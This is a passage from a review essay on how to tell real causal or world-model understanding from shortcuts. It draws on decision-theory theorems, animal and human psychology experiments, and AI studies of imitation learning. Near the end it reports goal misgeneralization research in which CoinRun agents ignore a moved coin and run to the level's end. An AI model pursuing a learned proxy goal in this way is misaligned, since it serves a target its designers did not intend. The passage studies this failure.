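The proof again uses the point where the agent's choice flips. Suppose a worn lever opens the door in 30% of pulls, and the agent will pull it ten times. The agent can win by stepping left first and then getting at most *k* openings, or by stepping right first and then getting more than *k*. Its first step shows which outcome it is pursuing. The chance of at most two openings is 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65, so the best agent steps right for *k* = 2 and left for *k* = 3. From the switch at *k* = 3, the evaluator estimates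 the probability as 3/10. This estimate is rough, because any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36 would produce the same switch. A hundred pulls would narrow the range considerably.

The error bound is loose for rare events. If P is one in a thousand, the bound at *n* = 50 and δ = 0.04 is about 0.0065, more than six times P. An agent could therefore meet the standard even if its policy didn't distinguish a rare event from an impossible one.

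Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. At a depth of 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption of a uniform failure rate. However, the agents were built to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a world model from agents known to have one, but it didn't test whether agents built without one acquire it.

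The researchers present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, whose robots moved around offices without a central model. The theorem doesn't imply that those robots had a hidden model. They had a handful of behaviours and never faced hundreds of either-or goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. A fielder who uses Chapman's rule to catch a ball doesn't meet them either.

### When perfect success reveals nothing about the dynamics

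The second theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that pursue only immediate goals, which they must achieve with their next action. Such an agent can be optimal for every immediate goal, yet its policy doesn't rule out any value from 0 to 1 for any transition probability.

An agent with only immediate goals just has to know which action is best. If the left lever opens the door in 90% of pulls and the right lever in 20%, the best policy is to pull left, and the same is true if they work in 2% and 1% of pulls. The proof uses a simpler case, a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are. A policy for immediate goals can still reveal which action is best for each outcome.

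Richens and Everitt's agent also makes only one decision, yet an evaluator can recover a whole causal model from its policy because the evaluator can change the surroundings in known proportions. In the lever room, *q* provided a scale for measuring the lamps' reliability, and *k* provided one in the ten-pull game, but a fixed one-step task has no such scale.

Many ordinary tests consist of separate one-step tasks, such as classifying an image or answering a multiple-choice question. The theorem about long goals does not apply to these tests, even when the score is perfect, and Richens and Everitt's theorem applies only if the evaluator also varies the conditions very widely.

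Older theorems in decision theory assign beliefs to an agent on the basis of its choices, but as Richens and colleagues point out, those beliefs need not be true. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain standards of consistency acts as if maximising expected benefit according to some set of beliefs. It may even be possible to assign beliefs and desires to an agent that acts purely at random.

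### New goals and new surroundings

The theorems about changing surroundings and changing goals imply different kinds of model, and the model for changing surroundings requires more causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues explain this with two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y within the same time step. To plan for any goal in an unchanged world, an agent only needs to know how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action. Almost any such set of probabilities fits "Y causes X" as well as it fits "X causes Y".

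The two lever rooms illustrate this. In both, the agent can expect the left lever and left lamp to go together in 47.5% of trials, the left lever and right lamp in 2.5%, and so on. It could use these figures to plan for any goal, such as opening the door three times in a row while the left lamp is on. It would not need to know whether the rods determine the lamps unless somebody reached in and changed one of them.

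So an agent that can pursue any goal in its usual surroundings must have a world model, but it may lack the causal model it would need if the surroundings changed. It does have some causal knowledge, because transition probabilities record the effects of its own actions, but Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much.

### Random choices, hidden states and partial models

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options in every either-or goal would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also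 weaker, with a possible error of about 0.044 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and a depth of 501, compared with 0.032 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

Surprisingly, the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make every attempt the goal requires. Only the first move requires knowledge, because it commits the agent to one of the two options. The goals also refer to the true states rather than to what the agent sees, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, the agent might need no knowledge of the underlying world. Cifuentes also suggests that penalising slowness might make the result false.

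Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each offers only two alternatives, such as getting a certain result several times in a row or failing to get it several times in a row.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question in *World Models in Pieces* whether any realistic agent meets the original conditions. They prove that if an agent chooses by the current state alone and falls at all short of the optimum, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds at every depth. Because small errors compound, an agent that does 99% as well as possible at each of 500 independent stages would complete the whole sequence less than 1% as often as the best agent.

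They therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. An agent shopping online may need an accurate idea of what happens when it logs in or submits an order, while its beliefs about the rest of the site can be quite wrong. If its failure rate on the relevant goals is below one half, the possible error is

(1/(1 − 2δ)) × ( 1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P) )

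For P = 0.5, *n* = 50 and δ = 0.04, this bound is about 0.02, a fifth of the earlier one. Increasing the depth shrinks only the first term in the second bracket, so the agent's failure rate eventually limits the precision.

The certification procedure takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. Evaluators can therefore use it only to confirm that an agent's policy matches a fact they already know.

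### Right sums from wrong digits

Researchers have also studied how wrong a system could be despite a perfect score. They look at neurosymbolic systems, in which a neural network identifies concepts in the input and a fixed logical rule combines them into an answer. In a standard task, the network reads two handwritten digits and the rule adds them. Training feedback indicates only whether the total is right.

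*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case in which a system fits the training answers as well as any version of it could, but has learned the wrong concepts. Suppose a network is trained on the sums of only two pairs of digits, (0, 6) and (2, 8). If it reads the first pair as (3, 3) and the second as (5, 5), it gets both sums right but every digit wrong. More training on the same pairs can't correct it, because its sums contain no errors to learn from.

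Some new pairs wouldn't expose the problem either. If the network reads each image separately, it reads both 0 and 6 as 3, and both 2 and 8 as 5. It therefore gives the correct total of 8 for the new pairs (0, 8) and (2, 6). Only a pair such as (0, 2) reveals the error, because the network again answers 8 when the correct total is 2.

A wide enough range of examples would close this loophole. If the network had to add every digit to itself, and read both images in the same way, it could get every sum right only by reading every digit correctly. As in the other theorems, success on a wider range of cases restricts what the system can have learned. But training data often leave many readings open. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) points out that nine pairs of digits add up to 10.

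Their experiments suggest that the effect can be large and that a few labels can greatly reduce it. On a version of the addition task, a method that learned from the totals without any labelled digits identified only 27% of digits correctly. Their own method, which also received one labelled image of each digit, reached 96%. The labelled images help determine the intermediate step, which the totals alone can leave undetermined. It helped that the researchers knew what the intermediate step should be, whereas in many real tasks nobody has a list of the right concepts to label.

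The digit reader also shows that a correct rule isn't enough. Its designers built in the rule for addition, but the system still misrepresents what it is adding.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems of Richens and his co-authors concern what someone could work out from an agent's policy. As they acknowledge, the theorems don't establish that the agent uses this information to plan, or that any part of it represents the world. Similarly, a reader could use a tide table to work out how long the moon takes to go round the earth, even though the table contains no representation of the moon.

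A lookup table like Block's would therefore qualify, and for the goals in Cifuentes's proof it could be small. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has at most 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With fifty either-or goals for each probability, the table would need 100,000 first moves. An agent that looked up its first move and then acted at random would pass every test the proof uses.

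This objection is weaker against agents that succeed at the full range of goals, because the number of goals grows so fast with depth that no real agent could store an answer for each. A neural network's choices depend entirely on its internal activity, so if its policy encodes a world model, that activity must contain the same information. The theorems therefore give researchers a good reason to look for world models inside very capable networks, as they have done with networks trained on the board game Othello.

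A second difficulty is that no finite test can establish the theorems' conditions. A variable with two values allows four local interventions: leave it alone, fix it at either value, or swap the values. Twenty such variables allow 4²⁰ combinations, or about a trillion, before counting mixtures in different proportions. The evaluator would also have to list every relevant variable and, to measure regret, know the best possible score in each case.

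If an agent passed 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, we could be about 95% confident that it fails fewer than one such test in a thousand. That may be enough in practice, but the proofs require a bound that holds in every case. The simulations by Richens and colleagues are somewhat reassuring because their method worked even with agents that failed badly at particular goals, but they tried it only in small worlds with known dynamics.

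The theorems are easier to apply in their contrapositive form. If an agent's policy doesn't encode an adequate causal model, then in almost all environments that meet the assumptions, some local change will make the agent do badly. The theorems guarantee that such a change exists, but they don't show how to find it or how likely it is to happen in practice.

Richens and Everitt draw a stronger conclusion: "There is no robust control without 'understanding'". They define understanding as learning a causal model of the underlying system. They are responding to the worry that AI offers competence without understanding, and they cite protein-structure prediction as an example. They argue that people can always extract an interpretable causal model from a controller that is robust enough.

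Under this definition of "understanding", the claim is well supported for the decisions their theorem covers. It also rebuts the view that an agent could become fully robust by accumulating shortcuts, without capturing what causes what. But "control" usually means acting on a system to change it, and their first assumption excludes such actions. They expect the result to extend to these cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof. The 2025 theorem covers agents that act on their environment, but it assumes that the environment's dynamics stay fixed, and it yields a world model that may omit causal relations. Neither theorem covers a controller that acts on its environment while someone else changes the environment's dynamics.

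## Experiments on animals and people

Nobody can check whether a real animal meets the theorems' conditions, but an experimenter can change one part of the animal's situation at a time and see whether it still succeeds. Psychologists have worked this way for more than a century, and some of their tests have turned out to be misleading.

### Clever Hans

The horse Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who showed him to visitors for free in a Berlin courtyard. Hans tapped his answers with his right forefoot and got bread or carrots when he was right. When asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He also appeared to read German, pick out the notes of a chord and work out dates. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

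In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, investigated whether von Osten was using tricks and concluded that he was not. Expert observers had found no signals, and von Osten's character and patient teaching seemed inconsistent with fraud. Hans had also answered a zoologist named Schillings, who came as a sceptic, when von Osten was away. The commission also ruled out unintentional signals of the familiar kinds. It never claimed that Hans could think, though many people took its report that way. Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who had called for the investigation, later admitted that he had not expected the explanation to lie in movements, because he could not believe that a horse would see what a circus manager had missed.

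*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments that solved the problem. Oskar Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. To test reading, he showed Hans numbers on cards that nobody present could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst mixed these trials with ordinary ones so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or moody horse.

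| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans's admirers attributed such results to his judgment of the questioner. They thought he could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer, lost respect for that person and gave silly answers on purpose. Pfungst's next experiment ruled this out, because the questioner always knew the answer and only Hans's view of the questioner changed. Wearing large blinders, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials where he could still see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 where he certainly could not. He also strained and tore at his lines to see the questioner, which he had never done before.

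An earlier version of this experiment could easily have led to the opposite conclusion, that Hans did not need to see the questioner. Von Osten had supplied smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen round them. Hans got 72% of those doubtful trials right. Counting them as trials in which he could not see the questioner, as von Osten did, would have put his score for such trials at about 53%.

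Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were making these movements. Von Osten's were so small that even visitors who had learned what to look for left convinced there was nothing to see.

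People might have been moving because they saw the horse finish, so Pfungst had two observers with stopwatches time the jerk and the end of the tapping separately. To go beyond correlation, he also tested whether the head movement controlled Hans. If it did, Hans should fail when a questioner suppressed the movement, and a questioner who made it deliberately should be able to stop him at any number. Pfungst reports that both happened. These tests were interventions on the cue itself, like taking over the lamp switches in the room with two levers.

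Many of the people who had dismissed Hans from the start were wrong too. One blamed von Osten's slouch hat and pointed out that Schillings wore one as well, although Schillings was usually bareheaded with the horse. Others proposed smell, or "N-rays" that the brain supposedly gave off. Von Osten's own theory was that Hans could hear a question spoken silently in the questioner's mind, and he had experiments to support it. When he blocked the supposed sound, Hans failed in 19 of 20 trials, and when he left a path open for it, Hans succeeded in all 28. But when Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans got some answers right with the sound supposedly blocked, and he did as well when nobody had asked the question, even silently. Pfungst concluded that von Osten had produced his results by expecting them.

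Guessing that Hans was using some simple cue was not enough, because there were a dozen simple explanations and nearly all of them were false. A false explanation could pass an experiment run by someone who believed it. Since then, the usual precaution has been to keep the animal's handler from knowing the right answer, and researchers who test language models need equivalent precautions.

### What it takes to act for a goal

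Pfungst found out what Hans was responding to, but not whether Hans stopped tapping in order to get a carrot. Under the strict definition of goal-directed action that Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out in 1990, an animal must know that its action causes the outcome and must want that outcome. Hans would meet this definition if he stopped at the head jerk because he knew that stopping brought him a carrot and he wanted one. He would not meet it if years of carrots had only strengthened a tendency to stop whenever a head jerked, but his performances would have looked the same in either case.

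Dickinson and Christopher Adams separated these possibilities in rats with a procedure called outcome devaluation:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for a particular food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter gives the rat that food and then makes it ill, so that it comes to dislike the food.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer produces anything.

Withholding the food in the last step matters because a rat that still received it could learn from the unpleasant result to press less. Without the food, a rat that presses less has to be combining two things it learned at different times: that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. A rat with only a habit has no reason to press less, because nothing in the second step changed its tendency to press.

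*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers that deliver pellets of different flavours. The experimenter devalues only one flavour. A rat that knows which lever produces which flavour should avoid only the lever for the devalued one, whereas a rat that felt generally unwell or discouraged would press both levers less.

In this version, the sight of a lever might remind the rat of the flavour it earns and put the rat off, even if the rat knows nothing about what pressing does. A single rod that earned one flavour when pushed left and the other when pushed right would rule this out. The rod would remind the rat of both flavours, so the rat would have to know what each push earns to choose between them.

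According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams was the first to find that rats press a lever less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. The usual interpretation is that knowledge of the outcome controls the pressing at first, and habit controls it later. The same rat can therefore succeed at the same task for different reasons at different stages of training, and its rate of pressing before the food is devalued may not show which reason applies.

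Psychologists have had trouble finding this effect in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits: Five Failures in Experimental Habit Induction*. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found that more repetition did not make people's responses less sensitive to a change in value, and reports that even the animal result does not always replicate. One possible explanation given in the paper is that human habits take weeks or months to form, far longer than a laboratory experiment lasts. Repetition did make people report that their responses felt more automatic.

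An animal or person that keeps responding for a devalued outcome may be acting without regard to the outcome, or may still want it because the devaluation did not work. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that deficient devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. This problem follows from the two-part definition, because the procedure is meant to change only the desire so that researchers can judge the knowledge from behaviour. If the desire never changed, they cannot use the behaviour to judge the knowledge. A rat that stops pressing for the devalued food is therefore better evidence of goal-directed action than a rat that keeps pressing is of habit.

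A rat that passes the test has learned that pressing the lever brings a certain food, which is knowledge about causes, but it may not know how the lever works. Without knowing that, it could not predict what would happen if someone rewired the lever, as the agent that inspected the rods could.

### The trap tube

Other experimenters have asked whether animals understand a mechanism they can see. In the trap-tube problem, food lies inside a clear horizontal tube that has a hole in the middle with a small trap beneath it. The animal is given a stick, which pushes the food out of the tube if inserted at one end and into the trap if inserted at the other.

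In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, Visalberghi and Limongelli gave this problem to four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube. After 140 trials each, three were still performing at chance. The fourth, Rb, got 95% of its last 60 trials right.

Rb could have kept the food out of the trap by understanding that food falls into holes, or by following a rule of putting the stick into the end farther from the food. With the trap in the middle of the tube, that rule always pushes the food away from it. When the experimenters turned the tube over, so that the trap pointed upwards and could not catch anything, Rb went on behaving as if it still could. When they moved the trap away from the middle, so that the rule would push the food into it, Rb succeeded in only 20% of trials. Guessing would have produced about 50%,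 so Rb was consistently applying the wrong rule.

Results with chimpanzees were more mixed. *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi, 1995) reports that two animals learned the task. Further trials with the trap off-centre ruled out the distance rule; one animal made a single mistake and the other made three in 30 trials. Limongelli and colleagues favoured the view that these chimpanzees understood how their action produced the result. However, the mistakes came mostly at the start, so the animals may have begun with the distance rule and quickly replaced it with another.

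A later chimpanzee, Megan, solved the ordinary tube in Daniel Povinelli's laboratory. With the trap turned upwards, she still put the stick into the end farther from the food in 39 of 40 trials. The researchers reasoned that an animal that understood the trap would have ignored it in this position, and concluded that Megan did not.

Adult humans do much the same. Ten American undergraduates tried to push sweets out of similar tubes, and none pushed a sweet into a working trap when they could avoid it. When the trap was upside down and the sweet lay nearer one end, they pushed from the farther end in 36 of 40 trials. When the sweet was in the middle, they pushed from each end equally often. They evidently preferred to push the sweet the shorter distance, a preference unrelated to misunderstanding traps.

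In a related problem, two rakes lie on a table that has a hole on one side, but the hole is in the wrong place to catch the food. When shown a diagram of one such table, 15 of 19 students chose the rake on the side without a hole, and 16 of 19 did so for another. Avoiding the harmless hole had no downside, and most students explained that it made them less likely to lose the reward.

The inverted tube is therefore a poor test, because both ends work and an animal that understands the trap has no reason to change what it was doing. This considerably weakens the case that Megan didn't understand the trap, but it does little to weaken the same case against Rb. When the trap was off-centre, the distance rule led to one end and an understanding of the trap led to the other. Rb chose the wrong end and lost its food. A good control has to separate the cue from the cause, as the coin-tossed lamps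 did, and penalise subjects for following the cue.

Failure on the original problem can also mislead. When researchers let great apes choose between pushing the food away and raking it towards themselves, all but one preferred to rake. Among those that raked, two orangutans and a chimpanzee avoided the trap only when it worked, as the inverted tube is supposed to require. The same three animals failed when they had to push, so testing them only on pushing would have led researchers to conclude that they knew nothing about traps.

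### Stones and water

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a jug until the water rises high enough to drink. Experimenters have turned this into a test by floating food out of reach in a tube of water. *How Do Children Solve Aesop's Fable?* summarises the early results. Rooks raised the water, preferred large stones to small ones, and chose a tube of water over a tube of sawdust. Of four Eurasian jays, two took little interest, and the other two learned over 15 trials to favour water over sawdust.

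In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014) gave New Caledonian crows six versions of a water displacement problem. The crows preferred water to sand, sinking objects to floating ones, solid objects to hollow ones, and a tube with a high water level to one with a low level. They failed when they had to take account of the tube's width, and when stones dropped into one tube of a U-shaped apparatus raised the water in another through a hidden connection. Jelbert and colleagues concluded that the crows had a sophisticated but incomplete understanding of displacement.

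Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind disputed this in 2017 after reanalysing the published experiments. They pointed out that the usual statistics are based on a bird's score over a whole series of trials, which mixes what the bird knew at the start with what it learned during the trials. When they estimated the two separately, they found strong evidence of trial-and-error learning in many tasks and an initial preference for the right option in only a few. They concluded that nobody had yet shown causal understanding in these birds.

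Suppose a bird guesses for its first five trials, notices what works, and then chooses correctly 90% of the time. After 20 trials it will have about 16 right. Guessing on every trial would produce a score that high only about six times in a thousand, so the score looks like clear evidence of understanding, even though the bird began with none. *Exploring the relative contributions of reward-history and functionality information* notes that birds usually get 15 to 20 trials, whereas children get three to five. This difference makes the two awkward to compare, although earlier work put the birds level with children of about five to seven.

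Each stone that lands in water also brings the food a little closer, so a bird could simply repeat whatever makes the food move. It could also pass a test because it liked handling the correct object more than the other. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* reports that such preferences influenced the performance of New Caledonian crows but not of children.

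Trial and error is the simpler explanation, but it must also fit the evidence. If crows only repeated whatever moved the food, they should have mastered the U-shaped apparatus, where the correct tube moved the food just as reliably. Their failure suggests that it mattered to them whether the effect made physical sense. Ghirlanda and Lind answer that the known properties of trial-and-error learning can also explain the failures. For instance, animals may learn less easily when an effect appears away from where they acted. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by keeping that distance the same while varying whether the connection was visible.

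A bird that learns by trial and error may still come to understand what causes what, since people also learn this by trying things. The best evidence of what the bird has learned is its first choice in a new arrangement, because it can't yet have learned the answer from feedback. A single first choice is right half the time by luck, so such a test needs many birds or many new arrangements.

### The two-step task

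Devaluation experiments also yield little data, because the only informative trials are the few between the change in value and the point when the animal learns that no food is coming. In 2011 Daw and colleagues introduced a task for people that aims to distinguish planning from habit over many trials, and dozens of studies have since used it.

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the original version of the task. A person first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to one pair of pictures, the "red" pair, in 70% of trials and to the "blue" pair in the other 30%. Option B does the reverse. The person then picks one of the two pictures and may win some money. Each picture's chance of paying drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the person has to keep learning.

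Suppose the person chooses A, happens to land on the blue pair and wins. Someone who merely repeats what has paid off will choose A again. Someone who plans will switch to B, because B is the usual way to get to blue. The two strategies agree after a common transition and disagree after a rare one:

| What happened on the last trial | Habit: repeat what paid | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Stay | Stay |
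| Rare transition, win | Stay | Switch |
| Common transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Stay |

These are tendencies, so researchers look at how often people repeat their choice after each kind of trial. Planning in this sense uses a world model, because the planner has to represent where each option usually leads.

Planning hardly helps in this task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won 55.7% of trials and a simple habit learner won 55.8%, against 50% for choosing at random. Experimenters who want animals to plan therefore need a version in which planning wins more rewards. Akam and colleagues also simulated a simplified version in which common transitions happened 80% of the time and each colour offered only one option. One colour gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The planner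 won 64.9% of trials in this version and the habit learner 59.4%.

The simple habit learner, which ignored transitions, now produced the planner's pattern in the standard analysis. Suppose red is the better colour. An agent that chooses A gets a common win in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of trials and a rare loss in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. A planner would stay after either outcome, and together they make up 80% of the agent's trials. For an agent that chooses B, they make up only 20%. A habit learner mostly chooses A when it already prefers A, and that preference makes it stay. In the analysis, this staying wrongly appears to be an effect of the transition. Adding a term for whether the last choice was the better one removed the false signal in this version of the task.

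Even after the correction, a more sophisticated habit can still look like planning. It consists of four fixed responses: the agent chooses A after a win on red or a loss on blue, and B after a win on blue or a loss on red. An agent that follows this table stays and switches exactly as a planner should, but never considers where A or B will lead. It would win roughly 60% of trials in the simplified task. Like Block's machine, it looks up its responses, though in a much smaller table. Unlike Block's machine, it can be detected from its behaviour, because its choices depend only on the last trial, whereas a planner's reflect several.

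Akam and colleagues then simulated an agent without this weakness. It keeps a running estimate of which colour gives better rewards and has a fixed response to each possibility. Its wins did not differ significantly from the planner's, and its choices looked very similar even over several trials. The researchers could tell the two apart only by fitting detailed models to large amounts of simulated data. This agent represents a hidden fact about its surroundings, so it is more than a habit. But it has no representation of where its actions lead, and it would go wrong if someone changed where they lead.

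*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the experiment for animals that addresses this weakness. Occasionally, A switches from usually leading to red to usually leading to blue. An animal that always chooses A when red is rewarded then picks the wrong option, while a planner that keeps track of the routes can adjust.

People in the original experiments may still have been planning. Akam and colleagues doubt that most of them were using these habits, because they did only about 200 trials and the experimenters had explained how the task worked. The risk is greater with animals, which need long training that gives them time to discover a table of responses. Small changes to the design can also matter. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, also found conditions in which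 pure habit learners produce the supposed signature of planning.

The task can also make people look worse at planning than they are. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making* cites an experiment that explained every part of the task through a story about magic carpets. People who heard the story relied mostly on planning, which suggests that much of the apparent habit in earlier studies came from people misunderstanding the task. Some of them may have been planning with a wrong model of the task, and the analysis would have counted their choices as habit.

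*The choice-wide behavioral association study* (Kastner, Yokota and colleagues, 2026) found another way this can happen. Earlier researchers had reported that people with more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts plan less in the two-step task. Kastner and colleagues searched the same data for every short sequence of choices associated with those symptoms. In many of these sequences, the person chose A, reached red as expected, won, and then chose B, which neither habit nor planning would lead them to do.

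The researchers then simulated people who planned equally well and differed only in how often they made this move. When they fitted the standard model to 50 such datasets, the estimates showed significantly weaker planning in 86% of them. The standard model explains behaviour as planning or habit, with a few adjustments, so it misattributes behaviour that comes from neither.

### Mice in changing mazes

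The worry about trained animals has proved justified. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) report that members of their group had found direct evidence that mice in a two-step task inferred the task's current state instead of planning. They therefore designed a task with too many situations for fixed responses to be much use.

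Their maze was a six-by-six grid of towers connected by removable walkways. On each trial a light came on at a randomly chosen tower, and the mouse had to go there to get a drink of water. A table of responses for one layout would need 1,260 entries, one for each combination of the 36 possible goals and the 35 other towers where the mouse could be. A new layout would make many of those entries wrong.

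A mouse could still do fairly well by always heading toward the light. To rule this out, Pereira and colleagues generated about 170,000 layouts by computer and picked two in which the shortest route often began by leading away from the goal. At those points, heading toward the light and following the maze's structure required different moves, just as the off-centre trap separated distance from danger. The mice mostly followed the structure, and did so well above chance on their first day in each new layout. The whole experiment yielded 282,855 choices to analyse.

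This is good evidence that mice learn which towers connect to which and use that knowledge to choose a route. But they had a whole session to explore on that first day, so the result shows that they learn quickly, not whether they can foresee the effect of a change. Edward Tolman's early maze experiments came closer to testing foresight by examining whether rats could find detours around obstacles. The modern equivalent would be to remove a single walkway while the mouse watches and record only its next choice.

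## Experiments on AI systems in simulated worlds

Removing one walkway while a mouse watches is awkward in a laboratory, but the equivalent change is easy to make in a simulation. The builder of a simulated world knows its rules, can change one without changing the others, and can test identical copies of an agent thousands of times. The builder also controls everything the agent encounters in training, so they can add a cue, remove it, and see whether the agent then learns something better.

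### A driver that copies its own brake light

A simple way to train an agent is to give it recordings of what an expert saw and did, and have it learn to take the same action from the same view. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine training a network to drive by imitation. The camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. If the dashboard were masked, the network would have to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it would drive better despite having less information.

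The brake light example is an illustration, not an experiment, but invented figures show why a network would learn to rely on the light. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and the driver brakes once a minute, for two seconds. In each frame, the light shows whether the brake was on a tenth of a second earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" disagrees with the driver only in the first frame of braking and the first frame afterwards, so it is right in 598 frames out of 600. A rule based on spotting pedestrians would be unlikely to match that accuracy. But when the network drives, its own braking controls the light. The light is off at the start, so the network never brakes. If something else switched the light on, the network would brake and keep braking indefinitely.

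*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls this the latching problem and traces it to a hidden common cause. The hazard that makes the driver brake also makes the light come on, so the light and the braking are correlated in the recordings. When the network drives, its own actions cause a distribution shift that breaks this correlation, even if the road and the car are unchanged.

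De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five standard tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the video game Pong. One set of networks received the expert's previous action, shown in the video games as a small number in the corner of the screen, and the other set did not. Both sets predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings not used in training. When the networks took control, those with the extra information either needed many more recordings to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the other networks but played worse.

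The same thing happened in an earlier experiment with simulated driving in Grand Theft Auto V, which de Haan and colleagues reanalyse. A network given the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one without it, but drove only about half as far (145 against 269 on the study's measure). It also averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the number of collisions varied widely.

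These networks misidentified what made the expert act. That is a narrower fault than having a wrong model of the world. A network could in principle represent that brakes stop cars and still brake in response to the light, because imitation doesn't require it to use that information.

The proposed remedy is a form of intervention. With *n* inputs, there are 2ⁿ sets that the expert might have been responding to. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any of these sets and ignore the rest. They then let it play using different sets and favoured the inputs that led to high rewards. In the hopping task, this procedure found the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of attempts. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number in the corner. But it needed inputs that corresponded to separate features of the scene, and it did worse when the researchers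 mixed those features together.

The problem remains seven years later. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving programs that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that associate actions with a camera angle and ignore their instructions. Each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any fix works on another case. Some researchers attribute these failures to the feedback between an agent's actions and what it sees next, rather than to causal confusion. The two explanations are compatible in the braking example, where the feedback exposes the program's reliance on the wrong cue.

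### The coin at the end of the level

An imitator is not rewarded for arriving safely. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested agents that learn from their own successes, which might seem less likely to pick up the wrong cue. The agents played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. An agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. A computer generated the levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a few of them. But in training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

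The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before. Like the agent that sought the light instead of the open door, it used its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

Retraining the agent with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and raising that share reduced it further. This is a surprisingly small share, because an agent that always ran right would still earn full reward in the other 98%. The original levels already varied widely in layout and dangers, so the agent learned to get past obstacles. It could not learn from that variety to seek the coin, because the coin was always at the end of the level.

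Smaller changes helped less in a related game, in which a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. These agents still relied on the location unless the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

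The researchers considered whether the CoinRun agent was moving right or heading for the wall, and further tests favoured moving right. That goal does not fully describe what the agent learned, because the part that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. The coin itself also had some influence on the agent, which missed the moved coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

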